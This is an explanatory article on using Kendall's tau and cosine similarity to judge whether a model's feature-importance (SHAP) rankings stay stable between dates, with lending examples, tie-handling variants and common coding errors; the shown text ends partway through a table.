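# Kendall's tau and cosine similarity as measures of how stable feature-importance rankings are over time

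## Feature-importance vectors and what stability means

A feature-importance method gives each input of a predictive model, called a feature, a number for how much it mattered to the model's output. This number is an *attribution*, and the attributions of all the features, listed in a fixed order, form an *attribution vector*. Anyone who keeps a model in use can compute this vector in January and again in June and compare the two. *Stability* is how similar the vectors stay from one date to another. Two common measures of it are Kendall's tau, which depends on how the attributions rank the features, and cosine similarity, which depends on the direction of the vector. Both are easy to compute but harder to interpret, because two vectors can differ for unrelated reasons, such as a change in the people the model scores or a change in the model itself.

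### Attributions for one applicant

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on five features: income, debt, age, tenure (years in the current job) and region. The model is linear, so it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It adds 2 points for every thousand of income, subtracts 3 for every thousand of debt, and adds half a point per year of age, 4 points per year of tenure and 10 points for living in a city. The average applicant earns 40 thousand, owes 10 thousand, is 40 years old and has 5 years of tenure. Six in ten live in a city, and the average score is 600.

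A 44-year-old city-dweller applies with an income of 30 thousand, debts of 18 thousand and 7 years of tenure, and the model returns a score of 570. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the attribution method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Income gets 2 × (30 − 40) = −20, debt −24, age +2, tenure +8 and region +4. These add up to −30, the difference between this applicant's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee require that, for every attribution method they consider, a base value plus the attributions equals the model's output.

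Most models in use are not linear, and then the credit is harder to divide. Imagine a rule that subtracts 30 points only when income is low *and* debt is high. Start from an ordinary applicant and lower the income first: nothing happens until the debt rises, so debt takes all the blame. Reverse the order and income takes it. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over the possible orders and gives each feature −15. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's Shapley value is a weighted average of the profit that he or she adds to every possible group of colleagues. In symbols,

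$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *D* is the set of all features, *S* is a subset without feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A *SHAP value* is an attribution of this kind.

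The sum has 16 terms for each feature when there are five features, and more than four million when there are 23. General-purpose programs therefore sample the subsets and estimate the values, with some error. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes the values exactly and quickly for models built from decision trees.

The formula also requires the model's output when some features are absent, but most models cannot run with missing values. SHAP fills them in with values from a sample of other cases, called the *background data*, and averages the resulting outputs. The averages in the linear example came from this background data. If the lender switches to a background sample with an average income of 35 thousand, the applicant's attribution for income shrinks from −20 to −10, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.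 In a starker example from Chen and colleagues, absent features are replaced with zeros, and recoding a gender variable moves its attribution from 0 to −10 while the model's predictions stay the same.

### Global importance, January and June

The sign of an attribution matters to the applicant because it shows, for example, that debt lowered the score and tenure raised it. Across the whole model, however, signed attributions can cancel out. If income lowers one applicant's score by 20 points and raises another's by 20, the signed average is zero, although income changed both scores considerably. Analysts therefore usually drop the sign before averaging over many cases, and the result is a feature's *global importance*. *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Brain Age Investigation in Athletes*, a study of brain scans after concussion, and *Enhanced and Interpretable Prediction of Multiple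 Cancer Types* both compute it this way. Global importance does not show direction, so if age began to lower scores by as much as it used to raise them, its global importance would stay the same.

Dividing each global importance by their total turns the vector into shares that add up to one. Suppose the lender gets these shares at two dates:

| Feature | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.40 | 0.30 |
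| Debt | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Age | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Tenure | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Region | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Whether the explanation has changed depends on what the reader wants to know. Debt has overtaken income as the leading feature, but the same two features still dominate, with 68 percent of the total importance in June compared with 70 percent in January. A compliance officer might care most about region, whose share has more than doubled, because region can be a proxy for residents' ethnicity or wealth.

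Kendall's tau measures how many more pairs of features keep their order than swap between two points in time. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two importance vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, Shivogo (2025) applies both to SHAP values from a lending dataset covering 2015 to 2024, using tau to measure how stable the ranking is and cosine similarity to measure how stable the direction is. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), on intrusion detection for networked devices, makes a similar division but measures order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is related to tau.

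### What may have changed between the two dates

If the lender keeps the same model and applies it to new applicants, the weights are the same in June as in January, so any difference between the vectors must come from the applicants, the background data or estimation error. In the linear model, a feature's global importance is the size of its weight times the average distance between applicants' values and the background average. If that distance grows from 5 to 8 thousand for debt, the importance of debt rises from 15 points to 24, even though the model still subtracts 3 points per thousand. *CredWise* (2026), a study of credit risk, compares SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 after a training period that ended in 2016. Lundberg and colleagues tracked a hospital model of procedure length to find the features that were degrading its performance over time.

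Retraining adds another source of difference because it can change the model's rules. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, describe a loan applicant who is told that a low salary was the main reason for a refusal and works to earn more. The lender then updates the model, and credit score becomes the main factor, so the raise helps less than the explanation suggested. Meyer and colleagues use "stability" for this situation and "robustness" when the model is fixed, but they note that the literature is inconsistent, and the wider sense of stability covers both. Shivogo also retrains, training each year's model on data from all earlier years. Such comparisons don't require SHAP. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) bases importance on how often a feature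 appears in the rules extracted for each period, and compares the periods using cosine similarity.

The two dates can also be two moments in the training of a single model. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) trained two small language models for five epochs, or passes through the data, and after each epoch computed attributions for the words in the same 500 texts. Because the texts never changed, any difference between epochs came from the model. Dhayalkar dropped the signs, scaled each vector to sum to one and compared neighbouring epochs by rank correlation, with cosine similarity as a possible substitute. Five epochs yield four differences, and the explanations count as settled from the first epoch at which two successive differences average no more than the median of all four. In every run, that was epoch 3. But this rule picks epoch 3 whenever the four differences fall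 steadily, so the agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Stability, fidelity and accuracy

A program that returned the January vector every month, whatever the model did, would be perfectly stable but useless, because it would lack *fidelity*, which is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) measures fidelity on a fraud detector. For each transaction, Ozechi sets the five features with the highest attributions to their typical values from the training period and records how far the detector's score moves. If the score hardly moves, those features were not driving it. Replacing the top-ranked feature moved the score about 24 times as far as replacing a feature picked at random.

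SHAP values can also lack fidelity to the model. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives a simple model for which SHAP assigns a substantial attribution to a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues explain one way this can happen. If the method fills in absent features with values that fit the features present, it spreads credit across correlated features, including ones the model never uses. Such an error could recur at every date without changing the stability score. Ozechi's rankings stayed similar from one period to the next while fidelity declined.

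Predictive accuracy, the share of cases a model gets right, is also separate from stability. Meyer and colleagues trained neural networks on life-expectancy data, then trained them further on a shifted version of it. They varied weight decay, a setting that penalises large weights. The explanations changed by 0.201 on average without weight decay and by 0.010 with the strongest setting. The networks were about equally accurate, so comparing their accuracy would not have revealed this twentyfold difference in stability.

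A model can also settle on a bad reason for its predictions with little loss of accuracy. In another experiment, Dhayalkar began about 80 percent of the training texts with a marker that gave away the answer. The marker's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, as the explanations were settling. Accuracy on texts without the marker was only two to five percentage points lower than in the runs without tampering. Someone without a clean run for comparison might miss a drop that small.

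### Who needs the answer

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, observes that global explanations mostly concern developers, regulators and validators (the staff who check a model independently of its developers), while customers want to know about their own case. It lists inaccuracy and instability as separate weaknesses of explanation methods. In the United States, validators work under the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other banking agencies to replace guidance from 2011. The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one way to check that a model is sound, and it describes monitoring as a check on whether the model still performs well when clients, data and markets change. It sets no enforceable standards, so a bank that tracks tau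 or cosine similarity does so by choice.

Refused applicants have stronger rights. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer-finance regulator's official interpretation of the rule on credit notices, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and accurately describe the factors it actually scored. Disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. One accepted way to choose them is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. For a linear model, this is the SHAP calculation with all applicants as the background. In the example, it ranks debt first, at −24, and income second, at −20. If average debt has risen to 14 thousand by June, the attribution for debt is only −12, and the lender would tell an identical applicant with the same score that income was the main reason.

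European law requires similar accuracy. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand and challenge the decision. Both rules require a lender to explain each refusal accurately, but neither requires its reasons to stay the same from one half-year to the next.

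Shivogo worries that a borrower may get a different explanation for the same outcome six months later and trust the lender less as a result. Meyer and colleagues value stability because people act on the explanations they are given. But the link between features and outcomes can change, which researchers call concept drift, and Ozechi points out that explanations should then change too. If the lender retrained its model in the spring because higher interest rates had made debt a better predictor of default, the rise in debt's importance from 0.30 to 0.38 would be an intended result. The rise in region's importance from 0.05 to 0.12 may have no such justification, and a single stability score would not distinguish between the two changes.

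## Preparing two vectors for comparison

Region's importance could have risen because of the lender's retrained model, new applicants or a software setting. Six choices the lender makes before calculating any score determine whether it can tell these causes apart, and each choice can change tau or cosine similarity by itself.

### Which cases to explain

The lender can explain the model's predictions for the same applicants at both dates, or for January's applicants in January and June's in June. If it keeps the applicants and all other settings the same, the vectors can differ only because the model changed. If it uses each date's own applicants, a change in who applies also affects the comparison.

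Suppose that between January and June, retraining raises the model's penalty for debt from 3 to 4 points per thousand, and the average distance between applicants' debts and the background average grows from 5 to 8 thousand. The importance of debt then rises from 15 points to 32. The old model gives 24 points on June's applicants, which suggests that the change in applicants added 9 points and the change in the model added 8. The new model gives 20 points on January's applicants, which suggests that the applicants added 12 and the model added 5. Neither split is the correct one, because the two changes multiply, but a lender that runs both models on both groups can report the range.

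A change of population can lower a score considerably. Ozechi left one fraud detector unchanged and explained its output on four successive batches of 59,054 transactions. The rank correlations between neighbouring batches were 0.81 to 0.83. A correlation of 0.82 after retraining the detector between batches would therefore not be enough, by itself, to show that retraining changed the explanations.

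Commercial monitoring tools often use each date's own cases. *Feature attribution drift for models in production*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a service that compares attributions in the training data with attributions in live data. The service has been closed to new customers since July 2026. Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* describes a service that makes the same comparison and also compares periods of live use. Both services can warn of a change in users while the model stays the same. *Explanation Shift* (2023) also keeps the model fixed, but trains a second model to guess from the attributions alone which population a case belongs to. If the second model guesses better than chance, the change in population has affected how the first model uses its features.

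Fixed cases also have a weakness, because they test the model only on the kinds of people they include. If the lender starts accepting students in the spring, a January sample without students cannot show how the new model treats them. When Meyer and colleagues retrained networks from scratch on shifted data, the explanations differed less than they had expected, given how far apart the networks were. They suggest this was because the networks were similar on the part of the data that the test cases covered.

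### Fixed or updated background data

SHAP compares each applicant with the background data, so changing the background data changes the quantity the lender is estimating. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a background sample are the average of the values computed against each of its rows. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who defaulted. The applicant's use of revolving credit raised the model's prediction when the background data were all applicants or only those who repaid, but lowered it when they were other defaulters.

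Updating the background data can also hide a change in the feature distributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) considers a model that adds two features. In the training data, the first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, but with the training data as background, the first feature's average attribution goes from 0 to +1 and the second's from 0 to −1. With the new data as background, the averages return to 0 and every attribution lies between −0.5 and +0.5, as in training.

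A fixed background is therefore better for finding out whether the model or its applicants have changed since January, and an updated one for finding out what sets an applicant apart from other current applicants. The choice may hardly matter in calm periods, since *RelShap* (2026) describes it as negligible as long as the background data resemble the model's training data. The lender can check this by computing June's vector with both backgrounds. *TriGuard* (2025) runs a similar check on images, measuring how much the attributions change when the reference is switched from a blank picture to a blurred copy of the original.

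Software can change the background data without the user noticing. If a user gives the Python library SHAP a tree model without background data, it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch, which the model stores, so retraining the model also changes the background. ModelOriented's R package kernelshap can draw its background from the cases it explains, so new cases bring a new background. Even when a user supplies a large table, SHAP's standard routine for tabular data samples 100 rows from it by default. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that attributions vary more between samples when the samples are small, so the lender should save those rows and reuse them.

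### Keeping or dropping the sign

Suppose three features have attributions of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in January and (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in June. Cosine similarity multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{-0.25+0.09+0.04}{0.38}=\frac{-0.12}{0.38}\approx-0.32$$

Removing the signs makes the two vectors identical, so cosine similarity and Kendall's tau are both 1. On the signed values, tau is −0.33 because one pair of features keeps its order and two pairs swap.

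A developer who only wants to know which features the model relies on can drop the signs of the attributions, but a lender that tells applicants what counted against them needs the signs. With signed values, tau would rank a feature at −0.5 below a feature at zero, even though the feature at −0.5 has more influence. It is better to rank features by the size of their attributions and check the signs separately. Meyer and colleagues check whether each model's most important features have the same sign in the other model. They also check whether both models have the same set of top features with the same signs, in any order.

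In *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Dineen, Kridel and colleagues (2023) take absolute values and divide each by their total before computing cosine similarity. Taking absolute values keeps the scores between 0 and 1, since vectors without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart. This method would also hide the change in the two-feature model above, even with a fixed background, because both features' average absolute attributions rise from 0.25 to 1 and each still has half of the total.

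### Averaging before or after the comparison

With thousands of applicants, the lender can average the attributions at each date and compare the two averages. Or it can compare each applicant's January vector with the same applicant's June vector and then average the scores, which requires the same applicants at both dates. Comparing case by case reveals individual changes that cancel out in an average, but the scores also reflect the estimation error in each applicant's vectors, much of which averaging first would remove. The same data can therefore give a score of 0.8 case by case and 0.9 between averages.

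Averaging first also gives more weight to applicants with large attributions. Suppose one applicant has absolute attributions of 60 for income and 40 for debt, and another has 1 and 9. Income leads in the average, with 55 percent of the total. If the lender first scales each applicant's attributions to add up to one, debt leads with 65 percent. Scaling each applicant's vector before averaging can therefore change both tau and cosine similarity, while scaling the averaged vector changes neither.

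The ranking also depends on how each feature's contributions are averaged across applicants. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* offers the mean absolute value, the median and the mean of the squares. Suppose one feature contributes 10 points for one applicant in ten and nothing for the others, while a second contributes 2 points for everyone. The second feature is twice as important by mean absolute value. The first is more important by mean square, at 10 against 4, but has zero importance by the median. Switching from one average to another between January and June could therefore reverse a ranking even if every applicant's explanation stayed the same.

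### Matching the features

Both scores need two vectors with the same features in the same order. Suppose the retrained model also uses savings, which takes 20 percent of the total importance in June, and the five original features keep their January proportions within the other 80 percent. If the lender compares only the five shared features, tau and cosine similarity are both 1. If it adds savings to January's vector with an importance of zero, cosine similarity falls to 0.91, and tau falls to 0.6 because savings has overtaken age, tenure and region.

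Zero is the right entry here because January's model did not use savings, so the feature could not affect its output. If the model had used savings but someone had failed to save the attribution, the lender should compare only the shared features instead of entering zero, and report how much of June's importance falls outside them. Entering zeros for several new features also creates ties, which affect tau.

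A feature's meaning can change even when its name stays the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, predicted whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. They replaced exact ages with five or ten age groups, trained a new model each time and compared the explanations with those from exact ages. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Some of this movement may come from retraining, but age also tended to become more important as the number of groups grew, which suggests that the grouping itself had an effect.

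Many models split a category such as region into several yes-or-no columns, one for each value. If January's model has one column for region and June's has four, the vectors don't match until the lender combines the four. Hwang and colleagues add the columns' attributions together. The lender should do this for each applicant before dropping the signs. If living in a city contributes +6 through one column and −4 through another, region's attribution is +2, but dropping the signs first would make it 10. Combining the columns of one feature is a separate decision from merging different features because they are correlated.

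### Keeping the method and its settings the same

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that any claim that a model's explanations are stable must name the explanation method. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and used two related methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, to make heat maps of the important regions at an early and a late stage of training. Their main score for comparing the early and late maps is overlap, which is the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. They also calculated the correlation between the two maps.

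| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. All three networks classify the images about equally well, so accuracy is not a basis for choosing between them. Under each method, ranking the networks by correlation exactly reverses the overlap ranking, so stability here depends on the score as well as on the model and the method.

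The experiment covers one set of images and two methods from the same family. It includes only the 2,430 of 3,354 images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. This prevents corrected mistakes from counting as unstable explanations, but a lender that copied the rule would exclude applicants whose decisions had changed, who may have the most reason to compare explanations.

Elangovan and Ting partly accept the objection that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, but they argue that this makes a single method an even weaker basis for general claims. They want journals and conferences to require at least two methods for such claims. A lender that only wants to compare January with June can make the narrower claim that its explanations were stable under one named method, with the same settings at both dates.

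Those settings include how the method fills in absent features. Suppose January's model uses salary and June's uses tax paid, which rises in exact step with salary, and the two models agree on every real applicant's score. If SHAP fills in values that fit the features present, it splits the credit equally between salary and tax at both dates. If it draws values without regard to the other features, salary gets all the credit in January and tax gets it all in June. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) found the same pattern in an experiment with two classifiers and perfectly correlated features. The two classifiers' attributions barely differed when the filled-in values fit the features present, but could differ greatly when they didn't. For tree models, the SHAP library's default approach depends on whether the user supplies background data, so supplying it at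 only one date changes the method.

Importance values also depend on the unit of the model's output. For one common type of tree model, the library explains the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) unless the user asks for probabilities. A one-unit increase in log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but raises a probability of 0.7 percent to only 1.8 percent. Switching to probabilities therefore gives more weight to the features that matter for applicants near even odds.

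A software upgrade can change the lender's settings. Since version 0.47.0, which SHAP's *Release notes* date to March 2025, SHAP's general-purpose routine has by default selected ten features per case and assigned zero to the rest. A release later that month corrected wrong SHAP values for missing data in some tree models. After an upgrade, the lender should recompute January's vector with the new version, which it can do only if it has kept the old model and data.

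The lender can then test the whole procedure on two models that behave almost identically. *Delta-Audit* (2025) compared models before and after an update and found that, in five pairs used as small-change controls, the ten most important features were the same in both versions. If such a pair gets a low score, the preparation may be at fault.

### A worked protocol

Dhayalkar's study of language models in training, *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, shows how these choices fit together. Because the 500 texts never changed, the features, which were the words of each text, always matched. The method was gradient × input, which multiplies the numbers that represent a word by the slope of the model's output with respect to them. It needs no background data. Dhayalkar compared the unsigned, scaled attributions text by text and then averaged the results:

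$$D_t=\frac{1}{500}\sum_{x}\left[1-\rho\left(E_t(x),E_{t-1}(x)\right)\right]$$

Here *E<sub>t</sub>(x)* is the vector for text *x* after epoch *t*, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation. *D<sub>t</sub>* is 0 if no word changes rank and grows as the order changes. The scaling does not affect *D<sub>t</sub>*, since dividing a vector by its total does not change the ranks. Dhayalkar needed the scaling for a separate measurement, the share of attribution that went to the planted marker.

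Dhayalkar ran both models on two tasks, judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether a sentence answers a question, with three random starts each. The differences between epochs fell early. At epoch 3, when the explanations counted as settled, average accuracy without the marker was 0.2 to 1 percentage point below its peak.

When the differences fall steadily, the rule always gives epoch 3. The median of *D*<sub>2</sub> to *D*<sub>5</sub> is then the average of *D*<sub>3</sub> and *D*<sub>4</sub>, which is the same average that the rule compares with the median at epoch 3. Differences of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 pass at that point, and so would differences a tenth as large. The protocol is a good model for preparing the vectors, but its stopping point therefore cannot show that the explanations changed little in absolute terms. A threshold based on repeated runs would be more informative.

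### Settings to store with each score

A later reader needs the settings to interpret a score, and the lender needs them to reproduce it. AWS's monitoring service asks users for several of them, including the background rows, the kind of average and the unit of the output. By default it does not save the attributions for individual cases. The lender should save them, with their signs, because it can then try another kind of average or a case-by-case comparison without running the explanations again. Its record for the January–June comparison might look like this:

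| Setting | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | January and June versions, both saved |
| Cases | The same 2,000 January applicants at both dates |
| Background data | 100 rows from January, saved and reused |
| Sign and scaling | Signs dropped; final vectors scaled to add up to one |
| Averaging | Mean absolute attribution, then one comparison |
| Features | Region columns added up before dropping signs; savings set to zero in January |
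| Method | SHAP for linear models, library version 0.52.0, output in score points |

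## Calculating Kendall's tau when features tie

Once the vectors are ready, the lender can calculate tau by comparing the features two at a time. Income ranks above age, tenure and region in both January and June, and so does debt. Age ranks above tenure and region at both dates. That makes eight *concordant* pairs, which keep their order. The other two pairs are *discordant*, because debt has overtaken income and region has overtaken tenure. If *P* is the number of concordant pairs, *Q* the number of discordant pairs and *n* the number of features, then

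$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}=\frac{8-2}{10}=0.60$$

Tau is 1 when every pair of features keeps its order and −1 when every pair swaps. The share of discordant pairs, those that swap, is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.60 means that 80 percent of the pairs kept their order, not 60 percent. One swap between neighbours lowers tau by 0.2 in a ranking of five features, but by less than 0.005 in a ranking of thirty, which has 435 pairs. The same tau can therefore mean one swap in a model with few features and dozens in a model with many.

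Some papers instead report a "Kendall distance", which, depending on the paper, is the number of discordant pairs (2 for the lender), their share of all pairs (0.20) or 1 − τ (0.40). *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), which studies how correlated features make rankings unstable, uses the number of discordant pairs and writes it as τ. For models trained on a breast-cancer dataset, its formula predicts a τ of 26.8, meaning that two independently trained models rank about 27 pairs of features in opposite orders. If the ranking covers all 30 features in that dataset, this is a tau correlation of about 0.88.

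### Four ways to handle ties

Two features *tie* when they have equal attributions at one date, most often because both are exactly zero. A tied pair has no order to keep or reverse, so it is neither concordant nor discordant. Let *T* be the number of pairs that tie only in January and *U* the number that tie only in June. Pairs that tie at both dates belong to neither count. The three variants of tau and a related measure, Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, all start from *P* − *Q* but divide it by different amounts:

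$$\tau_a=\frac{P-Q}{n(n-1)/2}\qquad \tau_b=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

$$\tau_c=\frac{2(P-Q)}{n^2(m-1)/m}\qquad \gamma=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Tau-a divides by the total number of pairs, tied or not. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the number of pairs untied in January's vector and the number untied in June's. Tau-c divides by the number of untied pairs there would be if the features were spread evenly over *m* values, where *m* is the number of distinct values in whichever vector has fewer. Gamma divides by only the number of pairs tied in neither vector. When no features tie, all four give the same score.

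*The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (Urbano and Marrero, 2017) explains why Maurice Kendall kept both tau-a and tau-b. Tau-a measures accuracy when one ranking is the true order and the other comes from an observer who cannot always tell the items apart. The observer should have separated them, so tied pairs stay in the denominator and lower the score. Tau-b measures agreement when two observers rank the same items and nobody knows the true order. If one of them declines to order a pair, that pair cannot show whether they agree, so tau-b adjusts its denominator for the tie. The lender's comparison is closer to the case of two observers, because January's ranking is not the truth about June's.

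### Ten features, seven of them zero

Consider a model with ten features, three with attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and seven with attributions of exactly zero, in both January and June. Of the 45 pairs of features, 3 are between non-zero features and 21 are between a non-zero feature and a zero, and all 24 are concordant. The remaining 21 pairs tie at both dates. Tau-a is 24/45, or 0.53, although the two vectors are identical. Tau-b and gamma are 24/24, or 1. Tau-c is 24/37.5, or 0.64, because it divides by the number of untied pairs there would be if the ten features were spread evenly over the four values, and here most of them are zero.

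The table compares the same January vector with five possible June vectors.

| What happens in June | Tau-a | Tau-b | Tau-c | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| The top two features swap | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| The seven zeros become tiny, distinct values | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| The second and third features fall to zero | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
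| The top three fall to zero and three former zeros replace them | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −1.00 |

When the top two features swap, one of the 24 untied pairs becomes discordant, so *P* − *Q* falls from 24 to 22. Tau-a drops by 0.04 and tau-b by 0.08.

The fall in tau-b from 1 to 0.73 is harder to justify. The three important features have kept their order and still rank above the rest. The other seven, which were zero in January, now have values such as 0.0001 and 0.0002, perhaps because the lender switched from an exact algorithm to one that samples. The 21 pairs among these seven tie only in January, so *T* is 21 and tau-b is 24 divided by the square root of 45 × 24. This effect grows with the number of zeros. With three important features out of fifty, the same harmless change would lower tau-b to 0.34.

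Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, presents Kendall's 1945 formula in a form that makes this drop easier to understand. Each pair of features gets +1 if the first has the larger attribution, −1 if it has the smaller, and 0 if they tie. This gives each date a list of 45 numbers, and tau-b is the cosine similarity of the two lists. January's list has 21 zeros where June's has +1 or −1. Those entries add nothing to the dot product but increase the norm of June's list, so the cosine falls.

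A real change can have a similar effect on tau-b. When the second and third features fall to zero, the model has lost two of its three important features, and tau-b is 0.61, not far from the 0.73 for a change that hardly affects anyone. Gamma is 1 in both cases because no pair reverses its order. A gamma of 1 can therefore be based on very few pairs, such as the 9 out of 45 when the two features fall to zero.

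In the last row, the model relies on three entirely different features, yet tau-b is only −0.38. This is the lowest possible score when each vector has three non-zero features out of ten, because most pairs of features tie at one or both dates. A reader who expects the worst possible disagreement to score −1 would mistake −0.38 for a much milder disagreement.

### Breaking ties at random

One way to avoid ties is to put the tied features in a random order. Each tied pair is then equally likely to be concordant or discordant, so on average it adds nothing to *P* − *Q*. The average tau over all possible orders is therefore *P* − *Q* for the untied pairs divided by the total number of pairs, which is tau-a.

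Urbano and Marrero check this with six items, A to F, whose true order is alphabetical. An observer puts C first and A second, ties B, D and F, and puts E last. Of the 12 untied pairs, 9 are concordant and 3 discordant, so tau-a is 6/15, or 0.4. The six ways to order the three tied items give taus of 0.6, 0.467, 0.467, 0.333, 0.333 and 0.2, which average 0.4.

The same argument holds when features tie at both dates, as long as the random order in June is independent of the one in January. But a single random ordering can give a result far from the average. In the ten-feature case, with no change in the importances, the result can fall anywhere from 0.07 to 1, with a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of about 0.15. Two analysts with the same vectors could report 0.4 and 0.7. Tau-a avoids this variation by giving the average directly.

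### Two coding errors

An analyst can also break ties by accident, by sorting the features by attribution, numbering them from 1 to 10 and calculating tau on those ranks. Many sorting routines leave equal values in their original order, so the seven zeros get ranks 4 to 10 in column order at both dates, and all 21 tied pairs become concordant. When the top two features swap, the code finds 44 concordant pairs and 1 discordant pair and returns 0.96. Tau-b should be 0.92 and tau-a 0.49.

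Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same problem in comparisons of search engines. On average, 26 percent of the documents were tied in the rankings they examined, which came from search-engine evaluations held between 2009 and 2014. A common practice is to order tied documents by their identification numbers. This inflated the similarity scores because it put the tied documents in the same order in both rankings. Corsi and Urbano studied rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top of a ranking, but breaking ties this way inflates tau for the same reason.

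A score of 0.96 is arguably reasonable, because two models that ignore the same seven features do agree about them. The features tie because neither model uses them, not because the method failed to distinguish them. Urbano and Marrero recognise that some items may be truly equal and that an observer is then right to tie them, but they leave a formula for this case to future work. Sorting is not an acceptable substitute, because its result becomes arbitrary as soon as the zeros change. If the seven zeros become tiny values in June, the code compares their June order with the order of the columns, and the score can again be anything from 0.07 to 1.

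To avoid the error, the analyst can pass the attributions directly to a function that handles ties, without ranking them first. The analyst can also give tied features the same rank, usually the average of the places they occupy. The seven zeros would then all get rank 7.

The other error comes from confusing a ranked list with a list of ranks. Suppose a program stores the feature numbers from most to least important, (5, 1, 4, 2, 3) in January and (1, 5, 4, 2, 3) in June. Only features 5 and 1 have swapped, so 9 of the 10 pairs are concordant and tau should be 0.8. If the analyst passes these two lists to a tau function, the function treats the nth entry of each list as the value for feature n. It counts 3 concordant and 7 discordant pairs and returns −0.4, from which the analyst could conclude that the ranking had largely reversed.

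The function needs two lists that give each feature's rank, with the features in the same order in both. In January, feature 1 ranks second, feature 2 fourth, feature 3 fifth, feature 4 third and feature 5 first, so January's list is (2, 4, 5, 3, 1). June's list is (1, 4, 5, 3, 2), and tau is 0.8.

Testing may not reveal this mistake. Two identical ranked lists score 1 with or without it. The score is also correct whenever the features' numbers match their January ranks. The lender's table lists the features in January's order, from income to region, so the ranked lists are (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (2, 1, 3, 5, 4). The faulty code therefore returns the right answer, 0.60. A better test is to shuffle the feature numbers in the same way at both dates and calculate tau again. A correct program gives the same score.

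### What the software returns

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, calculates tau-b by default and tau-c on request. According to its documentation, it does not offer tau-a separately because the other two equal tau-a when there are no ties. When there are ties, a user can get tau-a by multiplying tau-c by *n*(*m* − 1) and dividing by *m*(*n* − 1). For example, with ten features (*n*) and four distinct values (*m*), a tau-c of 0.64 gives a tau-a of 0.64 × 30/36, or 0.53.

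An example in the documentation can show which variant an unfamiliar program uses. It compares (12, 2, 1, 12, 2) with (1, 4, 7, 1, 0). Two pairs are concordant and six discordant, one pair ties only in the first vector, and one ties in both. SciPy returns −0.47, which is tau-b. The other variants all give different results:

| Variant | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | −4 / 10 | −0.40 |
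| Tau-b | −4 / √(9 × 8) | −0.47 |
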